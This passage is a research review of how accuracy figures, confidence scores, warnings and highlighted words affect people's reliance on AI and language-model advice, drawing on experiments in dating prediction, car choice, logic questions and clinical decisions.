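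Lai and Tan (2019) ran an early test in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who also saw a model's label, "genuine" or "deceptive", were right 61.9% of the time. Those who saw both the label and the model's true accuracy, about 87%, were right 74.6% of the time.

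Anyone who copied every label would have been right about 87% of the time, so people did better in this task the more they followed the model. The Lahore team instead hoped an accuracy figure would remind physicians that the model could be wrong.

Lai and Tan then told other participants that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it only slightly less when the figure was lower. Even those who read "50%" followed it significantly more than people who saw no figure, although a model that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less than with "50%" alone, and about as often as people who saw no figure.

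Lai and Tan connect the result with research showing that many people, including doctors, struggle to interpret numbers and act on them. Extra detail of any kind may also have made the model look more credible, since people followed it more even when the researchers highlighted random words in the review. Misunderstanding is a more likely explanation than a reasonable choice to follow a model described as 50% accurate. People who can only guess lose nothing by copying another guess, but that was just as true with the "5 out of 10" wording.

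An accuracy figure meant to make people cautious could have the opposite effect. If showing "50%" can raise agreement, showing "80%" or "90%" in a clinical tool may do the same, for wrong recommendations as well as right ones. In the Lahore trial, the figure may even have reduced the traffic light's benefit. For example, the 7.6-point gain could be a 10-point gain from the light minus a 2.4-point loss from the figure.

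There is weak evidence that showing the 87% figure helped participants spot errors. When they saw the figure, they followed right labels significantly more often than wrong ones, and with the label alone the difference was not significant. But the difference was also significant with random highlighting, which contains no information about the label.

The "5 out of 10" result supports giving accuracy as a count. However, Lai and Tan tried that wording only for accuracies of 50% and 60%, and "correct 9 out of 10 times" might sound like an endorsement.

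### What people are told and what they see

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied the model's stated accuracy without lying to participants. They built four models that were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate on one set of speed-dating records but made identical predictions about the 40 dates in the experiment. In their largest experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether someone would want to see their date again, read the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some people were not told any of the four accuracy figures. Halfway through, each person saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

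Before that screen, people followed the model more if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60% or 70%, or had been given no figure. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), the final answers of people given no figure agreed with the model about 75% of the time, and these people switched to its answer in about 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. Figures of 60% and 70% changed neither rate, and figures of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

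Unlike in Lai and Tan's experiment, low accuracy figures therefore didn't reassure people here. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the model's. But low figures didn't make people more cautious than giving no figure did. A bonus of ten cents per right answer made no detectable difference, though the stakes are much higher when a patient's health is at risk.

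The model's stated accuracy mattered less once people had seen the screen with the results. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they saw the screen, and 1.4% afterward.

People in every group also followed the model more after the screen, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it was right only 80% of the time. They apparently compared the model's accuracy with their own rather than with the advertised figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, so the screen showed nearly everyone that it had done better than they had. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that the comparison with people's own accuracy explained the changes better than a comparison between stated and observed accuracy.

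That means a figure such as 85% is a warning to some physicians but not to others. A physician who believes she would be right on 95% of the same cases has reason to be careful with the model's advice, while one who believes he would be right on 70% has reason to follow it more, even if he had expected the model to be more accurate.

Two further experiments varied how often the model was right in the first half. In one, 757 people were told that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. After people learned that it had been right only 55% of the time, those told 90% followed it no more than those told 60%. When the model had been right every time, the stated accuracy still had an effect. In the other experiment, 1,042 people were told either 50% or 90%. With that wider gap, the stated accuracy had an effect even after people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. The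 model's results affected how often people followed it whichever figure they had been told.

Unlike participants in these experiments, physicians rarely see their results right away. They may learn days later that a diagnosis was wrong, or never find out, so a stated accuracy figure might influence them for longer. Yin and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to experts or to high-stakes decisions.

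### An accuracy figure beside a confidence score

The Lahore panel showed ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a rating of the particular recommendation. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested a similar combination by giving 1,224 people the same dating task. Every prediction came with the model's confidence that it was right. Participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and later learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of the first 20 predictions. The model's confidence scores were between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others.

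When the model was right 55% of the time, people told it was 90% accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than people told it was 60% accurate. This difference was measured in the first half, before they knew how well the model had done. High confidence scores made people rate the predictions as 7.2 points more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often people followed the predictions.

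The table shows the effects in the second half, after everyone had seen the results. Each number is the difference between the high and low versions, in standard deviations.

| What was higher | Belief that predictions were right | Agreement with the model | Switching to its answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
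| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Accuracy on the first 20 predictions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The model's confidence had the largest effect on people's beliefs but the smallest on their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suggest that people might switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, in which case a modest rise in belief would often not change their decision.

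Physicians using the Lahore display may therefore give more weight to the overall figure than to the rating beside it. But the experiment is a poor test of a case-specific cue. It compared people who saw only high confidence scores with people who saw only low ones, so the scores worked much like a second overall figure. It didn't test whether the same person would treat a prediction with 95% confidence differently from one with 55%. Every group also saw an accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding one.

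### Disclosing the kind of error

Users can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which mistakes to expect. A system that screens for explosives can miss them or flag harmless objects, and two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make each mistake.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied this with 70 people recruited at a Canadian university, who looked for naval mines in sonar images. A target-recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. A rectangle on an image with no mine counted as a false alarm. The system was right on 83% of the images in both parts of the experiment. In one part, it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% of the mine-free images and missed 10% of the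 mines. The researchers told some participants the false-alarm rate before each part and told the others nothing.

Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more (p = 0.040), whether the rate was 12% or 24%. They were no better at telling images with mines from images without them. They also spent no more time on each image, so there is no sign that they checked more carefully.

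The information did change how readily participants reported a mine. Those who didn't know the rate became more inclined to report one when the system raised more false alarms, while those who knew it kept nearly the same criterion throughout. Disclosure therefore seems to have protected them from copying the system's bias, even though they said they trusted it more. That is useful, but it isn't an improvement in detection. They also had little to gain from trusting the system more, since participants as a whole were right on 84% of images in their second block without it and on 81% and 82% with it.

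### Performance information that didn't help

In Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), *Misplaced Trust*, 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars. They received recommendations from real models and, for some questions, short videos about the models. One of the videos gave the model's accuracy on that type of image, which ranged from 72% to 93%. How often people followed the model was unrelated to its stated accuracy.

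None of the videos improved people's answers. When a wrong recommendation didn't look unusual, people who watched the accuracy video during that question followed the recommendation more often than people who hadn't watched it. But people could sometimes choose which videos to watch, and those who watched one often watched others, so the accuracy figure may not have caused the difference.

Without a model, these participants judged 71.9% of the crowd questions correctly. Wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy by 36 points, and telling them how often the model was wrong did not prevent this drop.

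People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't have a feel for what it means. He and colleagues tested this by asking 281 people to approve or reject loan applications with a system's advice. One group saw no accuracy figure, another read that the system was 75% accurate, and a further group read that figure with a comparison to something familiar, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. The comparisons didn't help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, even those who weren't confident with numbers. A second experiment with 248 people gave the same result.

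He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on only 43% of these deliberately difficult applications, so most would have done better by following a system that was right 75% of the time. This fits with the dating experiments, where people followed the model more after seeing on a screen that it was doing better than they were. An accuracy figure helps people decide whether to follow a model only if they also know roughly how often they are right themselves.

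The recommendations for the ten applications were also less accurate than the stated 75%, because the researchers had chosen six correct ones and four wrong ones. A participant who believed the figure would have expected two or three errors.

### What about language models?

Studies of language models have found that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). But uncertainty about a particular answer is more like a case-specific warning than an overall accuracy figure.

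Direct tests of how people respond to being told a language model's accuracy are hard to find. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how these models persuade people and found no study that had systematically varied a model's stated or observed accuracy. Their four experiments varied how often the model was right, without telling people in advance.

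Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still followed the model.

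When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the model that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. People tended to rely heavily on the model at first and became more careful only after they saw evidence of its mistakes.

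This gives an accuracy figure more room to change people's behavior than it had in the dating experiments. If people start with high expectations of a language model and can't discover its errors for themselves, they could learn something they need to know from an honest figure. Researchers could test this with a simple extension, telling some of the people without feedback, before the fifth conversation, that the model had been wrong in all four earlier ones. If they then resisted the model as often as people who had received feedback, one sentence could replace that experience. But a fluent argument also makes the model seem competent, and one line above the text may not outweigh that impression.

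### A warning without a number

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three vignettes. Whichever diagnosis the student chose, feedback attributed to ChatGPT then explained why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

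Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio for changing was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates between roughly 8% and 32%, so the warning could have halved or doubled the number of changes. The trial found no effect but was too imprecise to rule out a large one, so the word "fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

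There was also little over-reliance for the warning to reduce. Students kept their own answer about 85% of the time when ChatGPT directly contradicted it. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. They support this with the average weight of advice, which was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. But with two options, a student either switches completely or not at all, so the 0.15 is simply the share of times students switched. Studies of numerical estimates let people move part of the way toward the advice, which makes the two averages hard to compare.

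The low rate may also come from the two-stage design, in which students committed to a diagnosis before they saw ChatGPT's advice. If they had seen the advice first, a warning might have had a larger effect.

The trial also can't show whether the warning led to better choices. The researchers wrote each vignette to fit both diagnoses, so neither keeping an answer nor changing it was clearly a mistake.

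Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it (p = 0.059). The difference could be due to chance, or the warning may have made some students think harder without changing their answers.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues' experiment on language-model advice tested three interventions, one of which was a permanent disclaimer. The other two changed how the advice itself looked, so the experiment is mainly evidence about case cues.

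### Saying where the model fails

A designer can also tell users which kinds of case the model gets wrong, as Cabrera and colleagues do in *Improving human-AI collaboration with descriptions of AI behavior*. Such a description falls between the two cues in the Lahore trial because it doesn't rate individual answers but lets users sort them by kind of case.

A good description could save as much time as a case cue. In the earlier example, checking only the 200 flagged answers saved far more time than checking all 700. If those 200 were the answers about patients with unusual symptoms, a physician who knew the model did worse on such patients could pick them out without a flag.

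The description must refer to something the physician can see before she knows the right answer. "Less accurate for myasthenia gravis" won't help her if the model recommends ALS and she hasn't thought of myasthenia. "Less accurate for patients whose weakness varies during the day" might, because the vignette includes that detail.

People who are shown a model's weaknesses don't always use that knowledge selectively. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise meant to help people judge when to rely on an AI system. In their study of 234 people, the exercise made participants rely on the system less, but not more appropriately. The researchers think seeing the system's weakness early may have discouraged participants from relying on it in general. The result shows the risk that users will remember only that a model is bad, although a debugging exercise differs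 from a written description of where the model fails.

### When should a figure make people more careful?

Telling users how accurate a model is should make them check it more if they had expected it to do better. Neither Lai and Tan nor Yin and colleagues asked participants beforehand how accurate they thought the model was, so their averages may combine people who expected a higher figure with people who expected a lower one.

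A better experiment would ask each physician to estimate the model's accuracy and her own, show half of the group the model's true accuracy, and record how often everyone goes back to the vignette. Seeing the true figure should increase checking among physicians who overestimated the model and reduce it among those who underestimated it. If checking falls in both groups, the figure is reassuring people whatever its value, as "50%" seems to have done in 2019.

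Benchmark figures for leading models are likely to reassure users. The 94.2% that heise online reported for GPT-5.2 on exam-style questions is higher than many physicians would expect or would claim for themselves. A designer who wants an accuracy figure to encourage checking needs one measured on cases like the user's own, including difficult ones, where accuracy is likely to be lower. The designer also needs to know how accurate users already expect the model to be.

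## Do warnings on particular answers make people check the right ones?

Experiments with warnings on particular answers have had mixed results. In one, red flags on doubtful numbers led many more people to look again, and twice as many made the right decision. In most other experiments, flags changed how readily people followed the model without improving their decisions. The results seem to depend a lot on whether people who decide to check can find the correct answer.

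### Red flags on doubtful measurements

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running an urban delivery service and choosing between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. In the first of two experiments, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. People using the language model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and did just as well on four easy choices.

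On the fifth choice, the task called for the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with its rear seats folded down, but the tool tended to give the figure with the seats up. Of the people using the tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people, who each made three choices. The tool now ran on GPT-3, an even older model, because OpenAI still disclosed its token probabilities. One group saw plain text, a second saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green. On the third choice, where the model tended to make a mistake, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with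 red highlighting and 58% with both colors. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference between the two highlighted versions is about two people. The researchers found schemes with more colors less effective in pilot tests.

Spatharioti and colleagues also recorded whether people checked the tool's answers. They counted how many of those who began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles outright went on to ask a meaningful follow-up question.

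| Display | Asked again on the second choice, when the first answer was right | Asked again on the third choice, when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Colored flags | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

People with flags asked again more often than people without them, by 38 percentage points when the answer was wrong but only 10 when it was right, which is the pattern a case-specific warning should produce. These gaps are based on small numbers, but other data from the experiment are consistent with them. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports that people made an average of 2.2 queries on the third choice with plain text, 3.0 with red flags and 3.6 with both colors. People with flags also slowed down on that choice, while people with plain text did not. On the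 first two choices, all three groups were about equally accurate, and only the group with both colors was measurably slower than the group with plain text.

The wrong figure was far too small for a large SUV, but people who saw it in plain text hardly ever acted on that clue. Flagging the same figure in red seems to have prompted people to use evidence they already had, as the selective-attention theory predicts.

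However, the researchers had set up the third choice so that the flags would work well. They gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one on that choice. The first answer therefore often contained an error, usually marked with a red flag, while answers to follow-up questions drew on the true measurements. This made asking the same tool again a dependable way to find the truth. Follow-up questions are less dependable with ordinary models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, nine people asked the model follow-up questions and still accepted its mistake.

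Participants were also choosing between only two vehicles, so anyone who saw red and picked the other one would have been right without checking. The follow-up questions suggest that this accounts for little of the gain. The experiment is good evidence that a well-placed flag can prompt people to check. It doesn't show how often token probabilities would put the flag in the right place, because the researchers had largely decided its placement in advance.

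### A test with logic questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues found much less benefit from highlighting. Their 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After giving a first answer, they read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often.

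One group read plain advice. A second group read the same advice followed by a general warning to verify the information. A third group saw words highlighted in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in a stronger red below about 37%. The last group saw the model's reasoning but not its final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, including the appropriate reliance ratio. d′ (discrimination) and c (the criterion) are calculated from the first two columns.

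| Version of the advice | Good advice taken | Bad advice rejected | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| General warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting raised the rejection of bad advice by 18 points (p = 0.01). The use of good advice fell by 14 points, though with fewer than 200 answers in each group this could be chance (p = 0.1). If both changes are real, participants barely improved at telling good advice from bad, but they went from leaning toward acceptance to leaning toward rejection. If the fall was due to chance, highlighting helped more than it appears.

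The group shown the general warning had a better combined ratio than the plain-advice group (p = 0.04), which is surprising because the warning was the same whether the advice was good or bad. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to discourage people from accepting advice out of habit. But this was the only significant result among their 12 comparisons of this ratio with the plain-advice group, which included several ways of scoring the bean estimates. The warning had no such effect on the bean task, and Kıyak and colleagues found no effect of a general warning on medical students. This evidence is too weak to conclude that a fixed reminder works better than a case-specific cue.

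None of the three changes significantly affected the share of correct answers. Across all groups, participants answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% after reading the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had followed the model whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever that was right. People who rejected bad advice often still answered incorrectly, because each question had five options and they could choose a different wrong one.

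On the bean task, highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice fully. They moved toward it about as often as people who saw it without highlighting, but only 30% adopted it almost completely, compared with 47%. Highlighting was also the only change that significantly lowered all three of the participants' ratings of the advice: its accuracy, its helpfulness and how confident it made them feel. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighted words gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the model than after right ones. They had noticed the highlights but apparently didn't know how to respond to them.

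### Why did flags work better in one experiment?

In the car experiment, the red mark fell on the cargo space figure that decided the answer, so anyone who doubted it knew exactly what to ask next. In an argument about a logic question, a low probability may only mean that the model could have chosen another word, and a false step can be made up entirely of words the model gave high probabilities. A reader therefore learns little about whether the argument holds from seeing a harmless phrase marked in pink.

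Research on programming supports this explanation. In an earlier study described by Spatharioti and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted parts of computer code written by a model. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code the model had given a low probability. Predicted edits are closer to what a programmer needs to know, because people edit code that is wrong for their purposes and have no reason to change an unusual but correct line.

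The participants also had different ways to respond. Car shoppers could ask again, whereas Bo and colleagues told their participants not to use outside sources and gave them no way to question the model, so they could only reread the argument. This makes d, the chance that a check finds the error, small in the formula for when a check is worth doing. A person who gets a warning but can't investigate it may reasonably discount the advice, which looks like general suspicion in the results.

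Bo and colleagues' participants had also already given their own answers, so they could easily respond to a highlight by returning to their first answer without checking anything. Answering first may also have reduced the highlights' effect, since it already makes people think. The car shoppers had no earlier answer, so to resolve a doubt they had to ask, guess or accept the figure.

Finally, the car experiment could hardly show whether a red flag discourages people from following good advice, because most of the answers on the first two choices were right and had no red flags. By contrast, Bo and colleagues gave equal amounts of good and bad advice and highlighted words in both.

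Researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating the car experiment and letting only half the participants ask follow-up questions. If red flags doubled accuracy among those who could ask and had little effect on the rest, the opportunity to check would matter most. If the flags helped both groups equally, people would be treating red as a reason to choose the other vehicle. Another group could see the same number of flags on measurements that don't affect the choice.

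In these respects, the physicians in the Lahore trial of both cues were more like the car shoppers. They could open the recommendation without first committing to a diagnosis. They could also return to the vignette for evidence against the recommendation, but the traffic light didn't show them where to look.

Being able to look things up doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, found no evidence that more extensive checking made a correct answer more likely, particularly on the harder tasks. Several of the harder tasks were medical questions on which many participants failed to reach the expert consensus. A warning on such a question could lead users to spend time checking without making their answers any more accurate.

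### Flagging words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three kinds of case-specific cue on identical answers to medical questions, using participants who did not work in medicine. One display shaded individual words red, using darker shades for less probable words. Another divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each an uncertainty score. The simplest showed a single uncertainty score for the whole answer as a red bar.

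| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Scores for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

The shaded words made people agree with the model more, by about six points whether it was right or wrong, possibly because a few red words make the rest of the text look approved. Signals based on token probability have thus led people to ask more questions about cars, reject more advice on logic questions, and accept more advice about medicine. A designer can't predict the effect of word-level highlighting from how the software calculates it.

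The scores for each step were meant to encourage scrutiny, but they reduced checking overall. People who saw them clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a cue, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They searched on about 34% of questions when the answer was wrong, but only 16% when it was right. The group without a cue searched about equally often in both cases, at 34% overall. The scores therefore seem to have reduced searches on right answers without reducing them on wrong ones. People who saw the scores were also less likely to click links when the answer was right.

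This is the study's best sign that a case-specific cue can direct checking toward errors, but people who saw these scores answered no more questions correctly. That was partly because the questions were hard and a search didn't reliably settle them. These participants also clicked fewer links overall, and some may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. One said they hadn't verified the answer because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

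Of the three, the single score is most like the number beside the Lahore team's traffic light. It had no significant effect on agreement, link clicks or searches, though people who saw it reported using web search more for wrong answers (51%) than for right ones (40%). It made them somewhat less confident in their own answers. They also answered a smaller share correctly, but that difference could be due to chance.

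The researchers chose common ways of estimating uncertainty and kept the scores even when they were poor, to reflect what models currently provide. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the displays may have failed because they contained bad information. To find out whether people can use good information, researchers need a signal they know is accurate.

### Accurate signals that didn't improve decisions

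In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After practicing on 20 records, the participants made 40 predictions and decided each time whether to replace their prediction with the model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers had confirmed that these figures matched the model's actual accuracy.

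People who saw the model's confidence figures chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. But final predictions were no more accurate with the figures than without them.

The reason is that participants were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Overall, they were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. A participant with a 52% chance of being right should still follow a model with a 55% chance. A low confidence figure therefore gave these participants good reason to doubt the model's answer, but no better answer to replace it with. When the model's confidence was high, they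 mostly agreed with it anyway.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that people with extra knowledge would benefit, so in half of the groups they hid each person's marital status from the model and told those participants about it. This did not significantly change how often people used the model's predictions. However, the model was almost as accurate without marital status, so knowing it gave participants little advantage over the model. The groups were also small, with nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment.

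Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger test with participants who were good at the task. In a simulation, 131 students each sent uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to accept the vehicle a recommender suggested or choose the only alternative, and then learned which was right. The recommender was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also labeled each suggestion "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% accuracy, and suggestions with each label were right exactly that often.

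| Information shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them. They accepted highly confident advice more readily and took longer over the rest, but the labels didn't help them tell right advice from wrong, even when they slowed down. If a "somewhat confident" label had made them examine the evidence more effectively, d′ (a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong) should have been clearly higher on those missions.

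Shifting the criterion isn't a mistake in itself. If both kinds of error cost the same and p is the chance that the advice is right, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

best c = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ d′

For somewhat confident advice, this is −0.22, almost exactly the students' value. For highly confident advice, it is about −1.2. The students were at −0.53, so they were much too reluctant to accept that advice. They made the right choice on about 88% of those missions and would have reached 90% by accepting every suggestion.

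The labels also had little room to improve the students' accuracy. With a d′ of about 2, a person who set the criterion perfectly would be right about 87% of the time without the labels and 89% with them. The students could see all the information they needed on the screen, and in training they had chosen correctly more than 80% of the time without any advice. A case cue helps less when people can already judge the advice themselves, and it helps little when, like the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, they can't do better than the model on the doubtful cases. It helps most when people could find an error if they looked but wouldn't look without the cue.

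Another change to the screen did help the students. When the screen showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which factors it had used, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and the students decided faster. They could see, for example, that the recommender had left out the effect of rain. Most of the benefit came from accepting more correct advice, and they rejected wrong advice about as often as before. Bo and colleagues' highlights had roughly the opposite effect. People rejected more wrong advice but apparently accepted less correct advice.

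Case-specific information helped pilots in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. The pilots had to respond to ice forming on an aircraft in flight, with advice from an automated system. Some knew only how reliable the system was overall, while others saw a graph of its current confidence, so the experiment comes close to directly comparing an accuracy cue with a case cue. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pilots who saw updated confidence made more accurate decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues add that these pilots were less prone to automation bias, but that many said they disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, which would mean rejecting low-confidence advice even when it was right.

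Disagreeing with the system whenever its confidence is low can still be a good rule for a pilot who has no time to check, if low-confidence advice is more likely wrong than right, or at least less reliable than her own judgment. If the system is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low, and she would be right 50% of the time alone, always disagreeing with it makes her worse off. A display that gives a color without a number encourages this mistake, because it doesn't show whether "low" means 60% or 20%.

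Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people sorted images of colored dots with an automated aid. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped. In a study that Fröhlich and colleagues summarize, people who used an automatic form filler with reliability indicators made more errors than people who didn't have the indicators. In Fröhlich and colleagues' own study, ten construction experts adapted their reliance on a planning tool to its stated reliability, and the researchers recommend displays such as traffic lights. Because the participants were few and were using the tool for the first time, the study is evidence about acceptance more than about the quality of decisions.

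Expressing doubt in the words of an answer may work better than adding a mark such as a colored bar, because users can't read the answer without reading the doubt. *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* (Ashbach, 2025) reports that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues reworded a language model's answers to reflect how confident the model was. The choice of words also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

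### Who acts on a flag?

Of the 31 people in the car experiment who were shown colored flags and had asked for an outright comparison on the third choice, 16 didn't ask again, even though asking took only another query. Some may not have noticed or understood the flag, but habit probably matters as well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to look for information, the strongest influence on checking was how prone the person was to check, whatever the context. Participants who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources.

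A flag can do little for someone who already checks everything, except save her some effort. It could do much more for a trusting user who rarely checks, if she notices it. An experiment could first ask people how often they check answers and how much they trust chatbots, then compare the effect of flags on habitual checkers and on everyone else. Flags that worked only on people who were already careful could raise the average amount of checking and still leave most over-reliance in place.

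Users are unlikely to look for this information themselves. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), about 95% of survey respondents said they checked some of a chatbot's answers but not all. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing the answers of several chatbots were among the least common ways of checking. The Lahore team's panel in effect did both for the physician.

### How do flags compare with making people think first?

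Designers can also try to prevent over-reliance by making advice harder to accept without thought, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, the screen might delay the recommendation or leave out the final answer. In a 2021 study included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with people making decisions about nutrition and found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

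In Bo and colleagues' study, withholding the answer raised the rejection rate for bad advice on the logic questions from 44% to 63%, almost exactly as much as highlighting did. Use of good advice appeared to fall less, by 8 points instead of 14, though neither drop was significant.

On the bean task, the advice described how to calculate the number but left out the last step, so participants had to do the arithmetic themselves. If any movement toward the advice counts as reliance, they rejected 43% of bad advice instead of 15%, but took only 67% of good advice instead of 91%. The extra effort made them rely on the model less, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ is about 0.3 in both groups). Bo and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't think the answer was worth calculating.

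The effort also took time. The researchers divided the time each person spent with the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. On the bean task, this ratio was nearly twice as high when the answer was withheld as when people saw plain advice. Highlighting also slowed people down significantly on both tasks, though by less, and the general warning added hardly any time.

A case-specific cue, unlike a forced delay, should take up time mainly on the answers it flags. In the car experiment, people shown only red flags were not measurably slower than people shown plain text on the first two choices. They took longer on the third, where the flag appeared. But Bo and colleagues' highlights appeared in both good and bad advice, so participants had colored words to interpret even when there was no error to find.

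## What happens when the warning is wrong or missing?

A case-specific warning can flag a correct answer, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a wrong one, which is a miss. A physician who gets a false alarm loses a few minutes or rejects good advice. A miss can be more dangerous, because she may accept a wrong diagnosis that she would have questioned on a screen with no cues.

### Acting on a warning and trusting its absence

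In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance means taking no action while there is no warning, on the assumption that all is well. Studies of AI advice use "reliance" more broadly to mean following the model's advice. A physician who accepts an AI answer because it has no red flag is relying on the warning system in Meyer's sense.

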